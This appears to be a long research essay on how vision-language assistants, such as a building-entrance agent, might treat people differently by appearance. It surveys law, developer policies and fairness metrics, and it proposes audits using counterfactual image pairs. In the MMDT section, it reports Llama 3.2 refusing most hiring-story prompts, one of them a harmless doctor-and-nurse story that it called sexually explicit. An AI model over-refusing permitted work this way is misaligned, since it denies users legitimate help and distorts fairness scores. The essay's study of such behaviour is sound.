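In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) studied what 28 people who were blind or had low vision wanted from image descriptions. The participants' preferences depended on where they came across the picture and why. A description that suits a news photograph may leave out what someone wants to know about a picture on a dating site. This counts against any fixed list of traits that a model must always mention or always omit.

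Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants rely on descriptions and are also described wrongly by others. They discussed when appearance matters to them and the harm of a wrong label for race or gender.

A model could respect both concerns by describing what is visible and leaving the label to the person pictured. It could mention "a woman with dark brown skin and a green headscarf", and add "Muslim" only if a caption or the woman herself had supplied the word. Even "woman" is an inference, and a transgender man might object to it. The description should also treat everyone alike, because mentioning skin tone only when it is dark presents white people as the default.

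Describing a person without naming their group doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the listener may infer the group from the description. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compared Facebook's policies for automatic image descriptions with the way museums write theirs by hand, and concluded that there is no easy way around such dilemmas. Still, a listener who hears about a green headscarf is in the same position as a sighted person who sees one, and can be just as careful or careless about what they infer from it.

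Suppose the building also has a blind receptionist, and the assistant describes visitors to her. If she asks what a visitor looks like, it should mention the scarf, since a sighted colleague would see it. That doesn't justify using the scarf to decide whether to open the door, so the same model may need different rules for its two jobs.

### Systems designed to react to appearance

Some researchers want models to adapt to how people look. *PicPersona-TOD* (Lee, Jeon et al., 2025) presents 18,148 conversations in which an assistant helps with tasks such as booking hotels and finding restaurants, and adjusts its style to a photograph of the user. GPT-4o wrote an impression of the person in the photograph, then rewrote the assistant's lines to suit that impression in formality, age and emotional tone. Greetings could mention the person's clothes, such as "Nice red hat!"

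Replies to children were easier to read than replies to adults, requiring 5.2 years of schooling rather than 6.17 by a standard readability formula. Replies also scored higher for politeness in formal contexts (14.6) than in casual ones (12.8), on a scale that counts polite expressions. Three evaluators read 100 of the conversations and rated overall user satisfaction at 3.76 out of 4 on average.

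However, the evaluators were rating how an assistant treated somebody else. The researchers took portraits from a public collection, matched them to existing conversations by mood, and had GPT-4o rewrite the users' lines to fit the faces. Someone might give a lower score if a model saw her own face and talked to her as if she were elderly.

One step in the method deserves attention because it builds group treatment into the data. For each conversation $i$ with $T$ turns, Lee and colleagues calculated the average change in the assistant's lines,

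$$PV_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(E(\tilde s_t)-E(s_t)\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the original line, $\tilde s_t$ the personalised one, and $E$ converts a line into a vector that represents its meaning. They then averaged these changes over everyone in a category, such as "senior", and deleted the conversations that were furthest from the average. This removed 1.98% of the data, including replies in medieval English, so its purpose was sensible. But it also means that an assistant trained on the result will have seen fewer examples of an older person treated unlike other older people.

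*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein, an animated character that talks to visitors seated in an armchair in front of a screen. The system uses a camera to estimate each visitor's age and gender and to recognise returning visitors. It also blurs the visitor's face and sends the picture to a version of GPT-4, which describes the clothes and accessories. The character can then remark that someone looks ready for adventure in blue shorts and a white shirt.

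The blurring gives incomplete protection because a description of clothes and accessories would still include a headscarf or a cross. An operator can switch the camera off, however, and Wampfler and colleagues report that the system still works without it. They demonstrated the system in 635 sessions at two large events but have not yet tested how much each component adds to visitors' enjoyment. There is little reason to estimate a visitor's gender if a conversation about relativity is just as good without the estimate.

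Both systems mostly change tone rather than what people receive, and there is little need to regulate a compliment on a hat. They also serve the people they observe, unlike a system that observes a stranger at a door. The risk increases when the system's impression of a person affects the content. An assistant that uses simpler words for a woman it takes for a foreigner may also leave out the cheaper but more complicated ticket. "Ask first" is easy to follow here, because a user can choose a formal or simple style from a menu.

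### Guesses about identity in discrimination law

Courts dealt with mistaken guesses about identity long before AI. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", even if the victim doesn't have that characteristic. If a guard questions a Sikh man because he thinks the man is Muslim, the mistake is no defence.

The Court of Appeal applied this to disability in 2019. Lisa Coffey, a police officer with some hearing loss, had done front-line work without difficulty, but the Norfolk force refused her a transfer because a senior officer feared she would end up on restricted duties. She won because the force had treated her as someone who had, or would develop, a disability.

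American law is less uniform. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, refers to "such individual's" race, religion or sex, and courts have disagreed about whether it protects people whom an employer has placed in the wrong group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, takes the view that it does. The Americans with Disabilities Act draws a distinction close to the one between a supposed group and a real need. It expressly protects anyone whom an employer or business regards as having an impairment from bad treatment on that basis, but reserves the right to adjustments for people who actually have a disability.

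In the best-known American case, Samantha Elauf wore a headscarf to an interview at an Abercrombie & Fitch clothes shop in 2008. The assistant manager thought she was suitable and assumed she wore the scarf for religious reasons, though neither of them mentioned it. A district manager then rejected her because the company's dress policy banned all headwear. The company argued that it couldn't have discriminated without actually knowing that she needed an exception.

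In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an employer that turns someone away to avoid making a religious exception can break the law even if it only suspects that one is needed. The Court added that Title VII requires more than neutrality towards religious practice, which suggests that ignoring religion isn't always enough for fairness. It left open whether an employer could be liable if it didn't even suspect that the practice was religious. A model that reacts to covered hair without representing religion raises a very similar question.

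The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more accepting of neutral dress rules. Samira Achbita, a receptionist in Belgium, lost her job because she wanted to wear a headscarf at work. The Court held in 2017 that a ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, but could be indirect discrimination if the employer could not adequately justify it. In 2015, the Court let a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma bring a complaint against an electricity company that had put meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. By the same reasoning, someone harmed by a wrong guess about her ethnicity should have a claim.

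But coverage depends on the setting as well as the trait. The EU's directive on race applies to goods and services, while its directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. If the assistant turns the woman in the headscarf away from a job interview, EU law on religious discrimination applies. If she has come to visit a friend, she probably has to rely on national law, which often goes further. Title VII wouldn't cover a social visitor either.

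British law lets a business treat disabled people more favourably than others, so nobody has a legal complaint if a wheelchair user gets a better route. American rules let staff ask about a service dog whose role isn't obvious. They may ask whether the visitor needs the dog because of a disability and what task it has learned to perform, but not about the disability itself. No one has to accept an adjustment, so a wheelchair user may decline a step-free route.

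### Biometric categories and inferred data

Discrimination law mostly concerns how people are treated. Two European laws go further and restrict the inference itself.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired image collections and for some police work. It does not cover inferring disability, sex or age. Systems that infer other sensitive traits from biometric data may still count as high-risk, and whoever uses one generally has to tell the people exposed to it.

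The definitions leave large gaps for VLMs. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or the way someone walks. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude clothes and accessories, including scarves and crosses, from biometric categorisation. So the ban could cover a system that guesses religion from faces, but it probably doesn't cover one that guesses it from a headscarf, which is a much better clue to a person's religion.

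To count as a biometric categorisation system, a system must also have the purpose of assigning people to categories. A general-purpose model meant only to open a door doesn't obviously have that purpose, even if it infers the visitor's ethnicity. The ban therefore applies more clearly to products that openly sort people than to models that infer such traits without stating them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, handles some of these cases better. It prohibits the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice decided that the prohibition also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. The case was about a Lithuanian rule requiring officials to name their partners, which can reveal the officials' sexual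 orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it.

If the assistant writes "Muslim" beside a Sikh man's name in the visitor register, the entry is probably sensitive data even though it is false. An ordinary photograph of him is a harder case. The GDPR's preamble states that photographs should not automatically count as sensitive, since almost any picture of a person reveals something about them. No court seems to have decided whether a model processes sensitive data when religion appears only in its activations and nobody records it, although this is the inference a visitor is least likely to discover.

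### What developers' own rules cover

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), include a section called "Uphold fairness". When helping users make decisions, a model should not show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". It should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. This is closest to a relevance test, but it does not also require that using the trait serve the person.

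In the example, a user asks the model to mark a student's proof, first with the name Mike and then with the name Maria. The mark should be 5 out of 5 both times. In the same section, OpenAI also tells the model not to avoid facts about groups, such as average test scores by ethnicity, so the model doesn't have to ignore group identity entirely. Neither users nor developers can override the rule. A model that followed the Spec would have to disregard the manager's instruction if told to question everyone in a headscarf.

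The wording may not cover an agent that makes decisions itself, because it refers to helping users decide. The privacy section has a similar gap, since it forbids answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, but an assistant can infer a visitor's religion without being asked. The Spec also directs the model to do nothing when two of its highest-level rules conflict. That is a cautious default in a conversation, but an assistant that controls a locked door would leave the visitor outside by doing nothing.

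Two of its examples about danger are more helpful here. In the first, a user reports that someone is hanging around outside her home at night and won't leave. The model should explain how to get help, but OpenAI says it would be overstepping if it contacted the police itself. In the second, a camera shows a user walking away from a lit stove, and the model should stay silent until it sees dark smoke. Both examples suggest waiting for evidence of danger in what is happening. That is also good advice for an assistant watching a man in a turban who has stood outside for ten minutes.

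OpenAI has since updated the Spec, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the fairness rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. One of these is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That should include people other than the user. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

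That subsection could encourage guesses about identity, though another default discourages at least one kind. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users may ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely by guessing their preferences. If a user's photograph shows a cross, the model should therefore not give her a Christian answer to a question about abortion unless she asks for one.

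The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the fairness rule has probably survived in substance. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness, because almost everyone agrees that a name should not affect the mark for a proof. A more difficult case is how to treat a turban in a badge photograph, where people who all want to be fair disagree.

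Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It relies more on judgement than on detailed rules, and lists fairness and privacy among the values Claude should weigh. It also tells Claude to refuse to take part in illegal discrimination or unauthorised data collection against users, even if the business deploying it orders it to. It asks Claude to respond to signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. The same approach would suit other traits.

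The protection against illegal discrimination is for users. Someone walking past a camera isn't a user, so she depends on Claude's more general duty to treat other people decently. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

Usage policies, which bind customers rather than models, are more specific about biometrics. OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2025 policy barred customers from using biometric categorisation to infer certain traits. Its list of traits closely followed the one in the AI Act, and so also left out disability. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that an update to Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November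 2026, tightened the rules on surveillance and AI-controlled hardware.

A customer can obey all of these policies and still have a model that acts on identity inferred from appearance, since the manager of the office building never set out to categorise anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledge that their models don't always follow the published rules.

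## Which fairness measures still work when the output is an action?

To check whether any rule for the entrance assistant works, the manager has to measure its results. The standard fairness measures come from research on classification, where a model sorts people into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "won't". In the formulas below, $D$ is the decision (1 if it is favourable), $G$ is the person's group and $Y$ is the correct answer, such as whether the borrower would repay.

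### The standard measures

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group:

$$P(D=1\mid G=g)=P(D=1\mid G=g').$$

Under demographic parity, a bank that approves 60% of the men who apply must also approve 60% of the women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. The bank could meet the condition by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women. And if men and women repay at different rates, the condition prevents the bank from lending to exactly the people who would repay, even if it could identify them perfectly.

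Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead:

$$P(D=1\mid G=g,Y=y)=P(D=1\mid G=g',Y=y)\quad\text{for }y=0,1.$$

In lending, equalized odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, and that the same holds among people who wouldn't. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay.

Calibration applies to models that output a probability, $S$:

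$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s\quad\text{for every group }g.$$

If the model gives some borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, then 70% of them do repay, whichever group they belong to.

Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined it as

$$\text{dist}\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\le d(x,x'),$$

where $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible decisions about person $x$. The function $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, and the model may not treat them more differently than that. If $d$ is 0.05, their chances of a loan can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

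Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote this as

$$P(D_{G\leftarrow g}=d\mid X=x,G=g)=P(D_{G\leftarrow g'}=d\mid X=x,G=g),$$

where $X$ is everything else known about the person. The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting everything that depends on it change too. This requires a causal model, which specifies what affects what. In one of their examples, people of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars. An insurer that charges more for red cars is then unfair to that race, even if it never looks at race, because the same driver might have chosen another colour if he had belonged to a different race.

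A counterfactual pair of images is a simpler test than counterfactual fairness, because only the cue changes. Morla and colleagues make this distinction about their own test, which swaps names on a profile, and they don't claim that it offers the stronger guarantee of a causal model. The simpler test is also more practical for a visitor at a door. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires someone to choose which imagined worlds to compare. Nobody knows how a woman would have lived if she had grown up in another religion, and the simpler test avoids that question because it only requires editing the headscarf out of her photo.

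Researchers disagree about how much the causal definition adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) is a reply to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022).

### Why the group measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model can satisfy both calibration and a version of equalised odds for scores only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people for whom $Y=1$. Even approximately satisfying both requires approximately meeting one of these conditions.

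For yes-or-no predictions, an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will reoffend. Then $p$ is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of flagged people who do. FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but $p$ is not, FPR must differ.

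In the paper's data on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, the recidivism rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants. If the tool had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 35% for both groups, it would flag 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 28% of the White defendants who didn't.

In the public argument about COMPAS, critics objected that its errors put Black defendants at a disadvantage, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one measure over another. At a door, I expect a visitor to care most about the FPR, because it is her chance of meeting a guard when she has done nothing wrong, while a guard needs the PPV to decide how seriously to take an alarm.

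### What fails when a model acts on a stranger

| Measure | What it assumes | What fails at the entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A known group and one favourable decision | The group may be a guess, and the assistant has four actions |
| Equalised odds | A correct answer, a known group, one decision and comparable errors | Nobody records the correct action, and some errors do much more harm than others |
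| Calibration | A correct answer, a known group and a probability for one outcome | The log may contain only an action |
| Individual fairness | An agreed measure of how similar people are | Nobody has agreed on one for visitors |
| Counterfactual fairness | A known group and a causal model | The assistant knows almost nothing about the visitor's life |

The biggest problem is the lack of a correct answer. If the assistant calls security about a man who has waited outside for ten minutes, and the guard sends him away, no one can tell from the log whether he was a thief or early for an interview. Records can also be misleading. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, where a clean record means only that the police haven't caught someone. The police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model that matches the records perfectly may still be unfair.

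There is a way around this when real threats are rare. If a share $p$ of a group's visitors are dangerous, and TPR is the share of dangerous visitors about whom the assistant calls security, then

$$P(\text{call})=p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

The rate of calls differs from the FPR by at most $p$. If one visitor in 1,000 is dangerous, the two rates are within 0.1 percentage points. The manager can therefore compare false alarms between groups fairly accurately without finding out who was dangerous.

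Nearly all alarms would be false in such a building. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculated that, at COMPAS's accuracy for violent reoffending, 47% of warnings would be correct if 17.3% of people reoffended, but 8% would be if 2% did. With the same accuracy and one dangerous visitor in 1,000, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. The shortcut doesn't work for requests for identification, however, because many visitors may have no pass.

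Unknown groups are a separate problem. As *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out, auditors can't directly apply group measures or counterfactual fairness when demographic information is incomplete. Guessing the groups from camera images tends to hide disparities. Suppose two groups are equally large and an auditor guesses wrongly for 20% of the people in each, with errors unrelated to how the assistant treats them. A true gap of 10 percentage points would then appear as

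$$0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6\text{ points}.$$

With a counterfactual pair, the auditor chooses the cue and doesn't have to guess anyone's group, but the result applies only to people who show that cue.

### Measuring actions directly

Suppose the manager has $n$ counterfactual pairs. The assistant takes action $a_i$ on one image in pair $i$ and $a_i'$ on the other. Let $r_k$ and $r_k'$ be the shares of the two sets of images that lead to action $k$. None of these measures needs a correct answer:

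| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbb{1}[a_i\ne a_i']$ | Who is worse off, and by how much |
| Difference in action rates | $r_k'-r_k$, for each action $k$ | Changes in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Difference in information requests | $r_{\text{ask}}'-r_{\text{ask}}$ | What the agent does with the answers |
| Difference in refusals | $r_{\text{refuse}}'-r_{\text{refuse}}$ | Whether the person gets help elsewhere |
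| Harm-weighted difference | $\sum_k c_k(r_k'-r_k)$, where $c_k$ is the harm of action $k$ | People for whom the same action is more harmful |

Information requests need their own measure because two people can get the same decision after very different amounts of trouble. At the entrance, for example, a request would keep the visitor waiting outside. In one condition of their test, Morla and colleagues let a model request one more piece of information before deciding, and compared how often it did so for each group. No tool supplied an answer, so the test measured only the requests themselves.

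Now suppose the manager tests 1,000 pairs of images and gets these results:

| Action | Hair uncovered | Headscarf |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door at once | 900 | 900 |
| Asks for identification | 80 | 60 |
| Calls security | 20 | 40 |

The assistant lets in 90% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity for admission. The flip rate could be as low as 2%, because changing the action in 20 pairs would be enough to produce this table. But the assistant calls security twice as often when the woman wears a headscarf.

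The four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, would also miss this. It compares how often groups receive a favourable outcome and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. If the favourable outcome is "no call to security", the rates are 96% and 98%, and their ratio is 98%, well above the threshold. For rare but harmful actions, comparing the rates of harm is better, and here those are 4% and 2%.

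To calculate a harm-weighted difference, the manager has to put numbers on the harms. Suppose a request for identification counts as 1 and a call to security as 20. The average harm per visit is

$$\frac{80\times1+20\times20}{1000}=0.48\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{60\times1+40\times20}{1000}=0.86.$$

The choice of 20, which someone could reasonably call arbitrary, affects the size of the gap in this example but not which group is worse off. The difference is $0.02\times(c_{\text{security}}-c_{\text{ask}})$, so the women in headscarves are worse off under any weights that make a call to security more harmful than a request for identification. In less clear cases, the manager should try several sets of weights and report whether the conclusion changes.

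Existing work already weights errors by their consequences. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) proposes a condition based on financial impact, inspired by equal opportunity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, use a general form, $E[U(Y,A)\mid G=g]$, in which the benefit $U$ to a person depends on both the correct answer $Y$ and the action $A$. When the correct answer is unknown, the weights can depend only on the action and on what the auditor knows about the situation.

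Opposite errors can also cancel out in a weighted average, as they would have in a simple average in the text-based police dispatch audit by Guey and colleagues. Auditors should therefore report the results for each situation before combining them.

### A hiring decision told as a story

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a group measure from classification to a choice based on images. They paired real photographs of people and told VLMs to imagine being a recruiter for a job, such as doctor, and to write a short story in which one of the two people got it. A separate language model then read the story to identify the person chosen.

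For men and women, their group unfairness score is

$$G=P(\text{the man gets the job})-P(\text{the woman gets the job}).$$

A score of zero means balance, so the measure is demographic parity applied to a hiring choice. With more than two groups, it averages the differences between one group and each of the others. The table gives the scores for hiring and the refusal rates across all the group and individual fairness tests.

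| Model | Hiring score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-4V | −0.447 | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.300 | 48% |
| Nova Pro | −0.203 | 0% |
| LLaVA | −0.068 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.010 | 85% |

Even within one benchmark, the direction of the bias depended on the story. GPT-4o gave the job to the woman in about 76% of its stories. But in stories about people in different jobs, such as a doctor and a nurse, its bias score was 0.285 towards men, and Gemini's was 0.649.

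Xu and colleagues attribute Llama 3.2's apparent near-perfect fairness to its refusals. It refused a request for a story about a doctor and a nurse, saying it couldn't create sexually explicit content. If a refusal counts as hiring neither person, a model that refuses 85% of the time can only score between $-0.15$ and $0.15$. Refusals also make Gemini's score hard to compare with GPT-4o's. If Gemini refused 48% of the hiring prompts too, its gap among the stories it wrote was about $-0.300/0.52\approx-0.58$, larger than GPT-4o's. Reporting refusals beside the score prevents this confusion. A hiring system would also need a rule for handling applicants when the model refuses.

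The test measures whose face a model picks when it has almost no other information. The prompt included no CVs, so nobody could judge who deserved the job. The photographs showed different people, whose clothes and expressions may also have differed, and the decision was fictional. These models are now old, but the score would have the same problem with newer ones.

### Small differences over many steps

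An agent can act on the same person many times. Suppose that at each step of a visit the assistant has a 5% chance of escalating, for example by calling a guard, when the visitor's hair is uncovered, and a 7% chance when she wears a headscarf. If the steps are independent, the chances of at least one escalation in ten steps are

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40\quad\text{and}\quad1-0.93^{10}\approx0.52.$$

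A gap of 2 percentage points at each step becomes nearly 12 points over the whole visit, but the ratio between the groups shrinks from 1.4 to about 1.3. The gap peaks at about 13 points after 16 steps and then narrows, because almost everyone eventually experiences an escalation. An audit should therefore report the rate at each step, how many people ever experience an escalation, and how many escalations each person gets.

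Real steps are rarely independent. If the assistant decides at the first step and never changes its decision, the chances stay at 5% and 7%. But if it writes "suspicious" in its notes after one hesitation and reads that note at the next step, the gap may grow faster than in the example. Only running whole visits reliably shows how the gap changes.

Each step in the example would satisfy individual fairness if the allowed difference between the two versions of the visitor were 2 percentage points, but the visit as a whole would not. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more generally that combining fair parts doesn't guarantee a fair system. In its college admissions example, students care about getting into at least one college with enough financial aid, so testing each college separately can miss unfairness in that outcome.

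Parts of a system that are each fair can also produce an unfair result when they compete for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser bidding for a single advertising space. Suppose the job advertiser bids for 40% of men and 40% of women, while the household advertiser bids for 20% of men and 50% of women and always wins when both bid. If the bids are independent, $0.8\times0.4=32\%$ of men see the job advert, compared with $0.5\times0.4=20\%$ of women, even though the job advertiser treated them alike. The entrance assistant could have the same problem if it can do only one thing at a time. If it gives any directions before it checks the calendar, and offers them more often to people who look foreign, those visitors will wait longer for the door to open.

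Several agents working together may add to the effect. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of fairness in such systems. In one, gender bias tended to increase after language models interacted with each other. The studies used different measures that are hard to compare, and only three covered disability.

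### When actions create the evidence

An assistant can also produce data that later seem to justify its behaviour. Suppose 5% of visitors have an expired pass, whether or not they wear a headscarf. If the assistant checks 100 of 1,000 visitors without headscarves and 200 of 1,000 with them, it will find, on average, 5 expired passes in the first group and 10 in the second. Someone who counts only the expired passes found may conclude that visitors in headscarves need more checks.

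Lenders have a similar problem, which researchers call selective labels, because a bank can't learn whether someone would repay unless it lends to them. Valdrighi and colleagues show that measuring fairness among accepted applicants can be useless. Equal opportunity, for example, compares the share of creditworthy people in each group who got a loan. Among accepted applicants, that share is always 100% in both groups, however unfairly the bank chose them.

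The bank could use a model to predict the missing answers, but this can create a false gap. For the share of people in each group who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues derive

$$\text{observed gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0),$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the bank rejects and $\epsilon$ is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose the groups repay equally often, but the bank rejects 30% of one and 10% of the other. If the model underestimates repayment by 20 percentage points among rejected people in both groups, the gap appears to be $0.3\times(-0.2)-0.1\times(-0.2)=-0.04$. The model is equally wrong about both groups, but the one that the bank rejects more often now looks 4 points less reliable.

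Valdrighi and colleagues propose an algorithm that accounts for this error while it learns whom to accept. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as one that had access to all the answers. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use the answers.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a bank often knows least about the groups it has excluded, so its uncertainty can keep them excluded. One remedy is exploration, which means accepting more people the model is unsure about and learning from the results. In their simulations, a simple version improved measures of fairness without reducing the bank's expected benefit. But exploration makes decisions partly random, so two people with the same application may get different answers, which could be unlawful in some settings. At the entrance, it might be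 acceptable to let in a visitor the model is unsure about if they can only reach the lobby, but it would not be acceptable to call security on people at random to learn more about them.

Decisions can also change people's circumstances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, calculated how lending affects a group's average credit score:

$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x\pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

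Here $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in their score if they get one. Suppose repaying raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 50% chance of repaying then loses 25 points on average. A bank that reaches demographic parity by lending to many such people could leave their group worse off.

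Liu and colleagues found that applying demographic parity or equal opportunity in lending can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average credit score. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers that average. This is only a limited defence of profit-seeking, because such a bank may still deny loans that would have helped. Fairness rules are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates how well the group repays.

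Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, is a natural way to include such effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) treats a person's features as the state, the model's prediction as the action and its later impact on the person as the reward. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) calculates group and individual measures over time for hiring and fraud detection, and finds that satisfying one kind doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. For the assistant, the later impact might be that a visitor misses an interview or decides not to come back. Neither appears in the door log, so the manager would have to ask people.

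### When equal treatment is the wrong target

Suppose the manager makes 200 pairs of images. In each pair, the same woman arrives on foot in one image and in a wheelchair in the other. The assistant offers the step-free route in 10 of the walking versions and 180 of the wheelchair versions. It calls security in 2 of the walking versions and 6 of the wheelchair versions.

The flip rate is at least 85%, but most of the flips are what the manager wants. The same rate would be alarming if the image pairs differed by a headscarf. The problems here are the higher rate of calls to security (3% compared with 1%) and the 20 wheelchair images for which the assistant didn't offer the route. Those 20 omissions can even count as successes under a flip rate, because doing nothing in both versions of a pair is equal treatment.

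A better measure compares people with the same need. Dwork and Ilvento use a general definition called conditional parity, which can be adapted to this purpose. If $N$ is a person's need, it requires

$$P(a=k\mid G=g,N=n)=P(a=k\mid G=g',N=n)$$

for every action $k$ and need $n$. This has the same form as equalised odds, with the need in place of the correct answer. The manager could use it to check whether Black and White wheelchair users get the step-free route equally often, and whether the assistant sends blind people to the lift when they would rather take the stairs.

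Conditional parity has a gap of its own, because an assistant that ignored every wheelchair user equally would pass. The manager should therefore also measure how often the assistant meets each need:

$$P(\text{need met}\mid N=n).$$

The right action may be a step-free route for one person, spoken directions for another and no special help for a third. The results, such as the share of people who reach their appointment on time, should be similar across groups.

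Individual fairness can allow for needs too, if each action has its own measure of similarity. The two versions of the woman differ a great deal for choosing a route, but not at all for calling security. Setting these measures takes judgement, and a careless manager could write a stereotype into them, for instance by declaring that women in headscarves "need" an escort. Dwork and colleagues want the measures to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation propose them.

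Auditors should ask visitors what they need. If the auditor guesses needs from the same images as the assistant, both may infer that a man with a hearing aid wants people to shout, and the audit will wrongly record his need as met. Counting only visitors who accept help misses those who were never offered it. If the assistant offers a step-free route only when it detects a wheelchair, the count leaves out visitors who walk but need that route because of a bad heart or a sprained ankle.

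## How can an audit separate discrimination from noise and from legitimate reasons?

Suppose the manager makes six versions of each camera image, showing a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and has the assistant rate from 0 to 100 how likely each visitor is to have business in the building. The highest and lowest of the six ratings typically differ by about 10 points, while two ratings of the same unchanged image differ by only 4.5 points on average. The manager should expect these numbers even if race and gender have no effect, because six noisy ratings span a wider range on average than two.

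### Six versions against two runs

The six ratings spread further because six random numbers are more likely than two to include an unusually high one and an unusually low one.

In an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, a test of models that make decisions about people with different names, Morla and colleagues divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two runs. They got about 2.4 and mistook this for substantial disparity. They later worked out what the ratio would be if the model treated every group alike.

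Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single rating is at or below $x$. The highest of $k$ ratings is above $x$ with probability $1-F(x)^k$, and the lowest is above $x$ with probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Adding up the difference over all values of $x$ gives the average gap between the highest and lowest rating:

$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\right]dx.$$

If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

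$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]}=\frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma}\approx2.25.$$

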